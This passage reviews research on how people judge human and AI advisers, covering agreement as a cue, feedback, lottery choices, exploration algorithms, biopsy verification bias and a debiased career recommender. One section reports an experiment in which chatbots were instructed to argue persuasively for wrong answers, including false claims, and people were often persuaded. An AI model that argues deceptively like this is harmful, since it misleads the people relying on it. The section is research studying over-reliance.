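Without feedback, people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones in the dots task but not in the dates task. The formula helps to explain why. In the dots task, the accurate adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 60%, so they agreed with participants 63% and 54% of the time, a difference of about five agreements over 60 trials. In the dates task, where participants knew less, a similar gap in accuracy changed the agreement rate by about 4 percentage points, or roughly half an agreement in 15 trials, which nobody could be expected to notice. The 45% is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about accuracy.

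The experiments on agreement are closer to the contrast between similar and complementary models. In the dots task, both advisers were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with participants more often. That adviser agreed with 84% of their right answers and corrected 39% of their wrong ones, while the other agreed with 66% of their right answers and corrected 83% of their wrong ones. Participants chose the adviser that agreed more often 61% of the time.

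In the dates task, the agreeing adviser was slightly less accurate than the other adviser (about 67%, against 71%). While participants were getting to know the advisers, the agreeing adviser's advice improved their accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 9 for the other's. Participants who got no feedback still chose the agreeing adviser 63% of the time. Those who got feedback showed no clear preference, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. This comparison alone therefore doesn't establish that feedback removes the preference for agreement.

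Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants on average had no preference between an adviser who was right more often and one who agreed with them more often. In the dots task, the first adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time. The second agreed 80% of the time, whether the participant was right or wrong, and was therefore right only 63% of the time. If people judged advisers by agreement alone, they should have favoured the second. Participants also had no preference on average in a version of the dates task in which they placed events on a timeline. With feedback, they chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, the largest preference in any of the nine experiments.

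Individual participants differed widely from the average. Without feedback, some chose the accurate adviser every time, some chose the agreeing one every time, and the rest fell in between. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some people may prefer accuracy and others agreement, though they can't rule out that people who saw no useful difference between the advisers chose arbitrarily. Each person took part in only one experiment, so we don't know whether these preferences are stable.

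They also suggest that the agreeing adviser may have made participants suspicious. An honest adviser should agree with you more often when you are sure, because you are then more likely to be right, but this one agreed just as often when participants were guessing. That seems a plausible reason for some of them to reject it. It also implies that a model that shares a person's real errors could be harder to spot than one that agrees indiscriminately, because it would often agree when the person felt sure, including when they were wrong.

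### Agreement on the cases people feel sure about

Pescetelli and Yeung had already proposed that people give more weight to agreement when they are confident in their own answer, which they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If you are certain of an answer, an adviser who disagrees must be wrong, but if you are guessing, you learn little about either of you from a disagreement.

It makes sense to judge advisers mainly on the questions that feel easy, provided that the feeling is justified. By the formula, on questions that a person gets right 95% of the time, an independent adviser with 80% accuracy agrees with them 77% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy agrees 59% of the time. On questions the person gets right 55% of the time, the rates are 53% and 51%, which are almost impossible to tell apart.

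The researchers tested the idea in three experiments with a similar dots task. The advisers were computer-controlled, but they had faces and spoke their advice aloud. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. People rated accurate advisers higher and followed them more. The effect of accuracy did not differ significantly between those with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance. Among those without feedback, accuracy had a significant effect on how much people followed the advisers, but not on how they rated them.

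The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied accuracy and agreement separately. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent, but did not rate the more accurate ones any higher. Accuracy had some effect on whose advice influenced them, but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, but participants still gave higher ratings to the advisers who agreed more often and were more influenced by them.

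The third experiment used three advisers with the same accuracy (70%) and the same overall agreement rate (58%). When participants were right, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with them 80% of the time if they felt sure and 60% if they felt unsure. The "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed with right answers 70% of the time regardless of how sure participants felt.

The 23 participants who got no feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest and were influenced by it most. Its lead was significant over the unbiased adviser but not over the anti-bias one. The 25 who got feedback rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing one lowest. They had good reason to, because confirmation is more useful when you are unsure than when you have made up your mind.

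The label "bias-sharing" is somewhat misleading. All three advisers contradicted wrong answers 70% of the time, so the bias-sharing adviser shared no more of people's errors than the others. Pescetelli and Yeung acknowledge that they did not manipulate bias itself. Their results show that people without feedback may favour an adviser that agrees with their confident answers, as a model with the same biases probably would, but not how people respond when those confident answers are wrong.

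### The same test with machine-learning models

Lu and Yin filled much of that gap using what they told participants was a machine-learning model. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates. For each of the first 20 cases, the researchers chose a date on which most people in a pilot study had given the same answer and felt sure of it. The majority was right on 14 of these and wrong on 6.

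Each participant saw one of three models, all right on 14 of the 20 cases. The high-agreement model always gave the majority's answer, so it made the same six mistakes. The low-agreement model got those six cases right but was wrong on six that most people got right. A third model fell in between. In this report's terms, the high-agreement model was similar and the low-agreement one complementary. Participants got no information about the model's accuracy or their own.

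All participants then answered the same ten difficult cases with the same advice. Those who had used the high-agreement model were significantly more likely to switch to the model's answer than those who had used the low-agreement one (by about half a standard deviation). They also rated the model as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable. Switching trended upward with agreement whether the advice was right or wrong, so more agreement reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance.

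This is better evidence than the uptake gap in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, where the two aids contradicted people on different cases. Here the later cases and the advice were identical, so the result cannot be due to people being easier to persuade on some questions than on others. People viewed the models differently only because the models' earlier answers had matched or contradicted their own.

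Once participants learned how accurate a model had been, its earlier agreement with the majority had no significant overall effect on how much they relied on it. In the second experiment, 466 people used models that agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases and were right on 50% or 80% of them. Participants learned the model's overall score before starting the final ten cases, and they relied more on the more accurate models.

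Among people whose model was 80% accurate, those it had agreed with less often seemed to rely on it slightly more, though the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these participants began to doubt themselves. Solving the formula for a person's own accuracy shows why they might. If a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with you 50% of the time, and you assume independent errors, your own accuracy must be (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 50%, no better than chance. If it agrees with you 80% of the time, the same calculation puts your accuracy at 100%. Both estimates would have been wrong here, but only the first would encourage a person to rely on the model.

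In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, telling participants how accurate the aid was did not close the gap in how often they took advice from different aids, perhaps because the mix of cases caused part of that gap. It may also be that these aids kept making different kinds of mistakes, whereas Lu and Yin's models behaved identically in the final stage.

Lu and Yin's third experiment complicates the role of confidence. They kept the amount of agreement roughly constant and varied whether people agreed and disagreed with the model on cases that felt easy or hard. Contrary to their predictions, agreement on easy cases did not generally increase reliance, and disagreement on easy cases reduced it only if people's agreements had also been on easy cases. When the agreements were on hard cases, disagreement on easy cases made no detectable difference, perhaps because these people had come to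 doubt their own ability as well as the model's. The analysis used only 308 of the 402 participants because the researchers had to exclude some afterwards to make agreement comparable between groups, so I would not put much weight on the details.

### More agreement, more confidence, but little more reliance

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence against the idea that agreement makes people rely on a model. The researchers expected homophily, the tendency to favour those who resemble us, to extend to algorithms. In their experiment, 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years.

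Ten of the first 15 cases were hard. The researchers had trained two models that gave opposite answers on these ten, so they could control whether the advice matched a participant's first answer. It matched on nine, five or one of the ten. Everyone then saw advice from the same model on 15 new cases.

People the model had agreed with on nine cases did not rely on it significantly more than other participants did. Without feedback, going from one match to five raised the uptake rate by about 9 percentage points. This result was borderline, but it was clearer when the researchers looked only at difficult cases. Going from five matches to nine did not raise the rate further. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on reliance.

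Fogliato and colleagues' results may differ from Lu and Yin's partly because the two studies used different kinds of cases. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people felt less sure, and a model's agreement with a guess is weak evidence of its quality. Fogliato and colleagues had also told all participants that the model was well calibrated and shown them its estimated probabilities, so participants had less need to judge it by agreement. The difference could also be noise, since more than 40% of the people Fogliato and colleagues recruited failed the attention checks and the rest were divided among 18 conditions.

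Agreement from the model made people more confident in their own predictions. Without feedback, participants whose predictions the model had matched five times rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those it had matched once. Nine matches may have added another 0.17, but that increase was borderline. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. The researchers picked the model to fit each participant's answer, which participants had no way of knowing, so its agreement was no evidence that the answer was correct.

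Uptake rates cannot measure the harm done when an adviser confirms a wrong answer. A person who becomes surer of that answer may act on it more boldly or be less willing to listen to the next adviser who disagrees.

### Preferring a source and being persuaded by it

Jaquiery and Yeung measured whom people chose to hear from, but people may not follow the advisers they choose. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, reported two studies of geopolitical forecasting in which people said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, people preferred a combination of human and algorithmic advice to either alone. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was.

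When people decided whether to revise a forecast, they responded mainly to how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the adviser was relative to them. Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm mattered much less. This result compares kinds of source rather than advisers with different track records, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people are more influenced by advisers who have agreed with them before.

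Pescetelli and Yeung cite earlier research in which people used agreement to judge individual pieces of advice, giving each less weight the further it was from their own opinion. This can be sensible, since someone with good grounds for a forecast of 20% should be suspicious of an adviser who says 90%. But it also means that people most easily dismiss a complementary model when their own forecasts are furthest from the truth, which is when it could help them most.

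### Reasonable inference or confirmation bias?

All this could be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, or it could be a reasonable inference from the only evidence people have. Once people can see directly how accurate each adviser is, those who merely enjoy being agreed with should still favour advisers who agree with them, whereas those who were using agreement to estimate accuracy should stop relying on it.

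The evidence mostly favours inference. People given feedback chose the accurate adviser over the agreeing one 83% of the time, and in Lu and Yin's second experiment, a single accuracy score was enough to remove any clear effect of earlier agreement. In Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, feedback even turned people towards the adviser that agreed with them less often when they felt sure. (Feedback can also mislead, but in these experiments it was accurate.)

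Inference doesn't explain everything. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, people with feedback still rated agreeing advisers higher than equally accurate ones who agreed less often, and the agreeing advisers influenced them more. Part of this could be slow learning, since participants had to track four advisers at once, but part may be a simple liking for agreement. Yet confirmation bias doesn't easily explain why participants without feedback showed no overall preference for an agreeing adviser over an accurate one. Media research is similarly mixed, according to Jaquiery and Yeung, with moderate evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them but only poor evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree.

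A reasonable inference can still give unreliable results. The person in the example above used a valid formula but concluded that the worse model was perfect, because of overconfidence and correlation neglect. Urging such a person to be more open-minded would probably do little good, since they already believe they are following the evidence. They need outside information, such as the right answers to a sample of cases or a warning that the model learned from people who think as they do.

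The same reasoning can also divide a group. In Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations, some agents began biased towards one answer and others towards the opposite one. Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their bias and distrust the rest, although they were not programmed to prefer agreement. The group did not split this way when agents could find out who had been right.

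## Choosing an adviser when outcomes are shown

In the dates task, people who learned the right answers usually chose the accurate adviser. Those advisers only gave answers, but a chatbot can also argue for its answer, and a good argument might lead people to trust it despite a bad record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using chatbots they instructed to be right every time, half the time or never.

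### Assistants that were always wrong

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They were right about half the time. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

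In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one was right half the time. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants then switched.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
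| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One the participant felt unsure about (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant felt unsure about (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant felt sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| One the participant felt sure about and had right | No | 38% | | 48% |

Four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time did not reduce uptake when participants got no feedback. Uptake fell when they got feedback, but 61% of the unsure participants still switched, compared with the 40% the researchers would have expected by chance.

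The last two rows come from the third experiment, which is the best test because the researchers decided at random who got feedback. The table leaves out those of the experiment's 420 students who saw only a bare statement of the assistant's answer. Participants were on average 95% sure of their answer to the fifth question, and they were right, so every switch was over-reliance. Feedback more than halved the share who switched on the unhelpful assistant's advice, from 48% to 21%.

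Participants who received no feedback could not use agreement to judge which assistant was accurate. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. The helpful assistant confirmed the right answers and corrected the wrong ones, while the unhelpful assistant did the opposite, so both agreed with the participant half the time. Under the formula for agreement rates, a person who is right only half the time learns nothing about an adviser's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. Someone who knew the subject better would probably notice a chatbot that was always wrong, because it would contradict most of their answers.

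Feedback also seems to have made people easier to mislead when the assistant had been right so far. The helpful assistant talked 67% of them out of a right answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Each group had only about 50 people, so the size of this gap is uncertain. But a gap makes sense, because the participants with feedback had twice felt sure, disagreed with the assistant and turned out to be wrong. It was reasonable for them to defer the third time. Even an accurate record of which adviser is better overall doesn't show when that adviser's next answer will be wrong.

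Participants without feedback caught some falsehoods. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they switched to the assistant's answer after 81% of disagreements in which it was right and 48% of those in which it was wrong. When the assistant only stated its answer, the figures were 25% and 32%, so hearing the argument seems to have helped people judge the answer. But bad arguments in earlier conversations did not make them trust the assistant less in the fifth.

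People who started out more confident were also better at distinguishing an AI's arguments for true answers from its arguments for false ones. Across all four experiments, people who started out 90% sure were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept an argument for a true answer than for a false one. For people who started out 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point, apparently because they had little to check the argument against.

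The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback to all participants, who were American adults. In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. After two right and two wrong answers, it persuaded only 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and use feedback mainly to withdraw it. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because an exploratory comparison that accounted for how often GPT-5 was arguing for the truth found that a good record raised uptake from 74% to 90%.

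The uptake rates are a poor guide to everyday use because these assistants deliberately argued for false answers, which ordinary chatbots rarely do, and participants had only five conversations with them. The difference between people with and without feedback is more convincing because it appeared again under random assignment.

### Right more often but worse on average

Each of those questions had one right answer, and all mistakes were equally bad. Decisions about investments and medical treatments are different, because an adviser can be right nine times out of ten and still do harm if the one mistake is bad enough.

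In an invented example, a person chooses repeatedly between 3 points for certain and a gamble that pays 4 points with 90% probability and loses 20 with 10%. The gamble does better in nine rounds out of ten, but its average is much lower:

average from the gamble = 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6

Suppose one adviser always recommends the gamble, another always recommends the sure 3 points, and the person sees how both options turn out. After ten rounds, 35% of people (0.9 to the tenth power) will not have seen the gamble lose, so to them the first adviser has a perfect record.

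More rounds of accurate feedback help a person who adds up the points, because the gamble is ahead 35% of the time after 10 rounds, 11% after 50 and 2% after 100. A person who instead counts how often each adviser was right becomes surer of the wrong one, because the adviser who recommends the gamble is ahead more than 99% of the time after 10 rounds and even more often after that.

The preprint *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* suggests that many people behave like the second person. It reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 online participants, who had a financial incentive to choose well. In the first, people with experience of the task advised others and tended to recommend whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. In the other four, new participants chose repeatedly between lotteries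 without knowing the odds, and could get advice from these people or from an algorithm. Some algorithms were designed to recommend the option with the highest average payoff, and others the option that was better most of the time.

Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, amplified their own bias towards the frequent winner. This often overturned any initial preference for one or the other. The pattern depended on how easily participants could tell which adviser was better most of the time.

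The lottery studies are some of the best evidence for the thesis, because feedback taught people to prefer the adviser that shared their bias. People seem to have gone by how often an adviser was right, even though the adviser that was right more often was not the better one. In the experiments where feedback helped, the same adviser was both.

Because rewards depended on results, people who followed the adviser that won more often could expect to earn less when its average was lower. It is hard to rule out that some people dislike losing most rounds, which would make their choice a matter of values rather than error.

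Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, in *trust in interactions with ai systems*, report a contrary result from a lottery experiment in which people could delegate choices to an algorithm. Most were happy from the start to delegate to one that maximised the expected payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would, based on their past choices, although it also avoided obviously bad options. People mostly stuck with their decision to delegate or not. After a payoff of zero, they were more likely to abandon the algorithm modelled on their own choices, but not the one that maximised the expected payoff.

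A possible explanation is that people in this experiment could judge the algorithms by their stated aims, and maximising the expected payoff sounds like a good aim. In the preprint's studies, people had to work out from experience which adviser was better, and a rare large loss is easy to miss. If this explanation is right, people may reject a similar model when someone describes it to them but come to prefer it after using it.

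### Algorithms that try new options

People can also judge an adviser by how it behaves, regardless of its results. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people prefer an algorithm that tries new options as readily as they do. Its online experiment, with 587 people in the analysis, found no such preference.

Participants saw ten boxes and opened one per turn for 70 turns, earning points each time. Each box had its own average, typically between 40 and 60 points, but a single turn could easily yield 10 points more or less. Participants had to choose between returning to a box that had given many points and trying others that might give more. They played three games alone, then three more with advice from one of three algorithms, except for a control group that received no advice.

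All three algorithms estimated each box's average from the results so far, and recommended the box with the highest score:

score = estimated average + φ × uncertainty about that average

The number φ sets how much the algorithm explores. It was 0.4 for the exploitative algorithm, 1.4 for the balanced one and 3.3 for the explorative one. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 50 points for every box and an uncertainty of 10. If a participant's first box yields 66 points, the algorithm raises its estimate for that box to 58, halfway between 50 and 66, and lowers its uncertainty about that box to about 7.1.

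| | Score of the opened box | Score of an unopened box | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitative (φ = 0.4) | 60.8 | 54.0 | Stay |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 67.9 | 64.0 | Stay |
| Explorative (φ = 3.3) | 81.3 | 83.0 | Try a new box |

The algorithms were almost equally good. Playing alone in 10,000 simulated games, the exploitative and explorative ones each earned about 61 points per turn and the balanced one 62. They therefore differed mainly in style, much as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' aids differed in which mistakes they made but not in how many.

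Participants' choices matched the advice on 57 of 70 turns with the exploitative algorithm, 54 with the balanced one and 35 with the explorative one. (The paper's table gives these as counts, but a caption labels them as percentages.) Participants also rated the explorative algorithm less helpful, at 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for the other two.

To measure fit, the researchers first compared how often a participant had switched boxes when playing alone with how often the algorithm recommended switching. If people preferred algorithms like themselves, they should have followed the advice most when the two numbers were close, and less as the gap grew in either direction. Among people who had switched less than the algorithm recommended, each extra switch in the gap was associated with 0.86 fewer choices that matched the advice. But that figure dropped to 0.17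 once the analysis allowed for how often the algorithm's advice changed. Among people who had switched more than the algorithm recommended, the size of the gap made almost no difference.

Matches are a crude measure, because someone who stays with a good box will match an exploitative algorithm without considering its advice. Bao and colleagues therefore also modelled each person's choices to estimate how much more attractive, in points, a box became when the algorithm recommended it. This increase was largest for people who explored more than the algorithm did. Among them, it grew by about 3 points for each further unit of difference on the researchers' logarithmic scale, so on this measure they followed an algorithm more when it was less like them.

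Bao and colleagues suggest that people took steady advice as a sign of expertise and changing advice as a sign of randomness. That seems likely, but practice may also explain part of the result. With practice, even the control group switched less, from 32 times per game in the earlier games to 22 in the later ones. The model uses the earlier games to estimate how much people explore, so its estimate of how much they followed the algorithm may include some of this practice effect.

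The algorithms also resembled people only loosely. People mostly explored at random, whereas the algorithms favored the boxes they had the least information about, so a person and an algorithm could switch equally often without exploring in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that matching a person's level of exploration does not make an algorithm more appealing to them, but weaker evidence about models that share a person's reasoning or errors.

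In the journal version, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about similarity. They add that people were reluctant to follow the explorative algorithm whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before.

The advice was still useful. In the later games, people earned 60.4 points per turn with the exploitative algorithm and 60.8 with the balanced one, compared with 58.9 in the control group. They earned 60.0 with the explorative algorithm, which was not significantly more than the control group earned. All three groups that received advice earned slightly less than the algorithms did alone in the simulations, so there is no sign of complementary performance, in which a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone.

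### When ignoring advice hides whether it was right

Participants in the box experiment got feedback on every turn, but only about the box they had opened. If they ignored a recommendation to try a new box, they never found out what was in it. The algorithm got no data on that box either, so its estimate stayed uncertain and it was likely to recommend the box again. Bao and colleagues found that the algorithms' advice looked more explorative as a result, especially to people who explored little, which may have made those people trust the advice even less.

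The same problem can arise in medicine. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse it mathematically, using the example of a doctor who gets a machine's advice on whether to perform a biopsy. Whatever the machine advises, the doctor finds out whether it was right only by performing the biopsy, which they call verification bias. Because the stakes are high, the doctor chooses what seems best for each patient and doesn't order biopsies just to test the machine.

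If a machine recommends acting and the person overrides it by doing nothing, the person can't see whether the advice was good. But if the machine advises against a biopsy and the doctor performs one anyway, the result shows who was right.

This selective evidence can favour a similar model over a complementary one. In an invented example, 20 patients have tumours, ten with typical signs and ten with unusual ones. Their doctor recognises only the typical cases and orders biopsies only for those ten patients. A similar model flags the same ten patients. A complementary model flags all ten unusual cases and six of the typical ones.

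| | Doctor | Similar model | Complementary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours found, out of 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Tumours found, out of the 10 that biopsies confirm | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The doctor sees only the second row, where the similar model looks perfect and the complementary one seems to miss four tumours in ten, although it finds more tumours than the doctor does. Every biopsy result is correct, and the doctor may have no prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, says in a summary of the research that people who keep overriding an algorithm are not necessarily averse to algorithms.

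In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the doctor sometimes follows the machine and can learn from the results. But under some conditions the doctor never works out which of them is better, and keeps regularly overruling the machine without ever dismissing it entirely. The doctor may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better, so missing feedback can lead to over-reliance as well as under-reliance. Their analysis shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are. In real hospitals, some missed tumours are found later, though perhaps too late for the doctor to connect them with the machine's recommendation from months before.

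In the example, all ten patients whom only the complementary model flags have tumours, so biopsies on any two or three of them would correct the doctor's impression by showing that the model detects tumours the doctor misses. But a doctor who relies on their own judgement has no medical reason to order those biopsies, because these patients look healthy to them.

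## Career advice with and without gender stereotypes

When a student turns down a program's suggestion of which subject to take, it is hard to say whether they have made a mistake, because the right choice depends partly on what the student wants. No test can settle the matter as a biopsy can for a suspected tumour.

This problem affects the best-known experiment on debiased advice, which Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023). They built two versions of a program that recommends college majors. One reproduced the gender patterns in its data, and the researchers tried to remove those patterns from the other. On average, students preferred the first version. The researchers conclude that removing gender bias from AI recommendations will not be enough unless people's own gender bias is addressed too. The experiment provides fairly good evidence of the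 preference but much weaker evidence that gender bias caused it.

### Taking gender out of a recommender

The program learned from 16,619 Facebook users who had stated their major and "liked" some of about 140,000 items, such as books, films, brands and sports. Some of the stated majors were jokes. The researchers dropped any major that appeared fewer than three times, which left 1,380 majors.

The program first trains a neural network to predict which items each user likes. During training, the network builds a list of 100 numbers for each user, and users with similar tastes get similar lists. A second model uses these lists to predict each user's major. The network never receives anyone's gender, but men and women like different things on average, so the lists still contain information about gender.

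To remove that information, Wang and colleagues averaged the women's lists, averaged the men's lists and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a gender direction, v, which they scaled to a length of 1. They then removed the part of each user's list that lay along it:

new list = old list − (old list · v) × v

In an invented example with two numbers per list instead of 100, the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a user's list is (2, 1). The part of the list along the gender direction has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along that direction. After the program does this for every user, the average man and the average woman have the same list. But if women in the data liked more novels, for example, the subtraction also removes some information about who enjoys reading, which is useful for recommending English.

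The two versions differed in other ways. The original, "gender-aware" version consisted of one model trained only on women and another trained only on men, and each student got the one for their own gender. The debiased version was trained on both. Wang and colleagues also removed the terms that made the debiased version favour common majors over rare ones. It therefore probably suggested rare majors more often, and students might reject those for reasons unrelated to gender.

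### Both versions were barely better than chance

To measure accuracy, the researchers trained each version on 70% of the users and checked how highly it ranked the stated majors of the other 30%. They repeated this with 25 random splits of the data. For each user, a version scored 1 if it ranked the stated major first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and so on, with 0 below a cut-off. To measure fairness, they took the gap between the average scores each major received for women and for men, then averaged the gaps over all majors.

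The table shows the journal version's results. The last column gives the average score for ranking the 1,380 majors at random.

| | Gender-aware | Debiased | Random ranking (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, top 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy, top 10 | 0.0041 | 0.0057 | 0.0033 |
| Accuracy, top 20 | 0.0065 | 0.0089 | 0.0051 |
| Gender gap in scores | 1.45 | 1.19 | |

Random suggestions would score (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) / 1,380 = 0.0015 for the top three, so the gender-aware version did almost no better than chance. The debiased version scored about one and a half times as high as chance, but it put the user's stated major in its top three for fewer than one user in 200. The test is harsh because a program gets no credit for suggesting a closely related subject, but we still should not assume that either version gave good advice.

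The test also treats whatever major a user chose as the right answer. If a woman chose English because she thought engineering was for men, a program that recommends English to her counts as accurate. The test therefore can't show whether the debiased version is a complementary model, one that is right when stereotypes have misled people.

The three published versions of the study describe accuracy differently. The 2021 preprint, *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, used a single split of the data and reported a much larger lead for the debiased version in the top three (0.0050 against 0.0009), but almost no advantage in fairness (1.12 against 1.14). A 2022 conference paper, *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?*, used the same figures and called the debiased version more accurate. The journal article calls the two equally accurate, although the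 debiased version still scored higher. The journal article's figures are probably the most reliable because they average over many splits.

### What students accepted

The user study involved 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. None of them were in the Facebook data, so the researchers had them rate 48 well-known items chosen to represent the data's main themes. The program then recommended three majors to each student. The researchers randomly assigned each student a version of the program, except that the 2.5% who were non-binary or did not state their gender always got the debiased one.

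The gender-aware version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased version recommended computer science to men and women about equally often (4.8% and 4.1% of the time).

Students said whether they would consider each major as a career choice. A "yes" counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average was 0.372 for the gender-aware version and 0.279 for the debiased one, a difference significant at the 1% level. Students also seemed slightly keener to use the gender-aware version again and to recommend it to friends, but these differences were borderline.

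Students also said whether they thought men or women dominated each recommended major. Acceptance averaged 0.364 when students thought their own gender dominated the subject and 0.230 when they thought the other gender did. It was 0.342 in the remaining cases, mostly because the student didn't know. This pattern came mainly from men, whose acceptance was 0.467 for subjects they saw as male-dominated and 0.145 for those they saw as female-dominated. Women accepted both kinds about equally.

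Few students expressed any prejudice. Only 5.5% disagreed that gender stereotypes in career choice are undesirable, and students' answers to this question did not predict which majors they accepted. Only 2% agreed that they wouldn't want a career dominated by the other gender, but answers to this question did predict which majors they accepted. Wang and colleagues suggest that some students gave the answers that sounded best, or had biases they were unaware of. That is possible, but we would see the same answers if most students were unprejudiced and disliked the suggestions for other reasons.

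The researchers therefore treat a student's view of which gender dominates a subject as part of a measure of implicit bias. This seems like a mistake, because a student who says men dominate mechanical engineering may simply know the enrolment figures.

### Perceived gender explains little of the gap

Wang and colleagues suggest that students liked the debiased version less partly because it recommended more subjects dominated by the other gender. These made up 25% of its recommendations, compared with 15% for the gender-aware version. We can use their figures to estimate how much this matters. If 10 recommendations in every 100 change from subjects that students associate with their own gender to subjects they associate with the other, average acceptance should fall by:

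0.10 × (0.364 − 0.230) = 0.013

The actual gap between the two versions was 0.372 − 0.279 = 0.093, so this explains only about one-seventh of it. Even if all students had reacted as strongly as the men, the fall would have been 0.10 × (0.467 − 0.145) = 0.032, about a third of the gap.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the difference in acceptance is entirely due to perceived gender, and stereotypes may also affect acceptance in ways that asking which gender dominates a subject doesn't measure. But it suggests that most of the gap had some other cause, such as unusual majors or the loss of useful information about students' interests. The study found that students preferred the gender-aware version and that perceived gender predicted acceptance, but the second finding may not explain much of the first.

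The results within each group are also weak. The link between perceived gender and acceptance was borderline significant among students who used the debiased version and not significant among those who used the gender-aware version. Each group had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### A stereotype, a settled choice or a bad suggestion

Suppose the program suggests nursing to a man and he says no. He may think nursing isn't a job for men. But he may also be in the third year of a history degree he intends to finish, or he may faint at the sight of blood, in which case the suggestion was wrong. He under-relies on the program only if nursing would have suited him and he turned it down because of the stereotype.

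According to the preprint, 82% of the students said they had already settled on a major, and whether a student was still open to suggestions predicted acceptance better than anything else the researchers tested. Only about 37 students were open to suggestions, or fewer than 20 for each version of the program. The conference paper lists this as a limitation, but the journal article leaves it out.

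Because the researchers assigned students at random, each version should have had a similar share of settled students. Settled choices therefore can't explain the gap on their own, but they could contribute to it. A settled student is most likely to accept a suggestion that matches their current major, and the gender-aware version probably produced more such matches because it favoured common majors and the usual choices of the student's gender. If a woman who already studies English accepts a recommendation to study English, we can't infer her view of engineering from that.

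The men's reluctance to consider female-dominated subjects may not reflect a stereotype, even though it looks like the clearest sign of one. Wang and colleagues suggest that women were willing to consider male-dominated careers because these often bring higher pay and status. If so, men may have avoided female-dominated careers because they pay less, not because women dominate them. The researchers also point out that an unbiased student might avoid a field because they expect, perhaps correctly, to face discrimination there.

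One way to distinguish a bias from a preference is to ask whether accurate information would change the person's mind. If a man would consider nursing after learning that men with his interests tend to enjoy it, his refusal was based on a mistake. If he knows this and still isn't interested, he has a preference, and a program that keeps suggesting nursing isn't correcting a mistake. Rejecting the program's advice is then not under-reliance, just as it wasn't under-reliance to reject advice from the AI with different values in the kidney-allocation experiment.

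Stereotypes can shape preferences, so it isn't always possible to separate the two. Wang and colleagues cite research in which girls already chose mostly traditional female careers in kindergarten. Even if a stereotype led a woman to dislike engineering from the age of five, her dislike is real. Whether a careers program should try to change it is a question of values that better accuracy figures would not settle.

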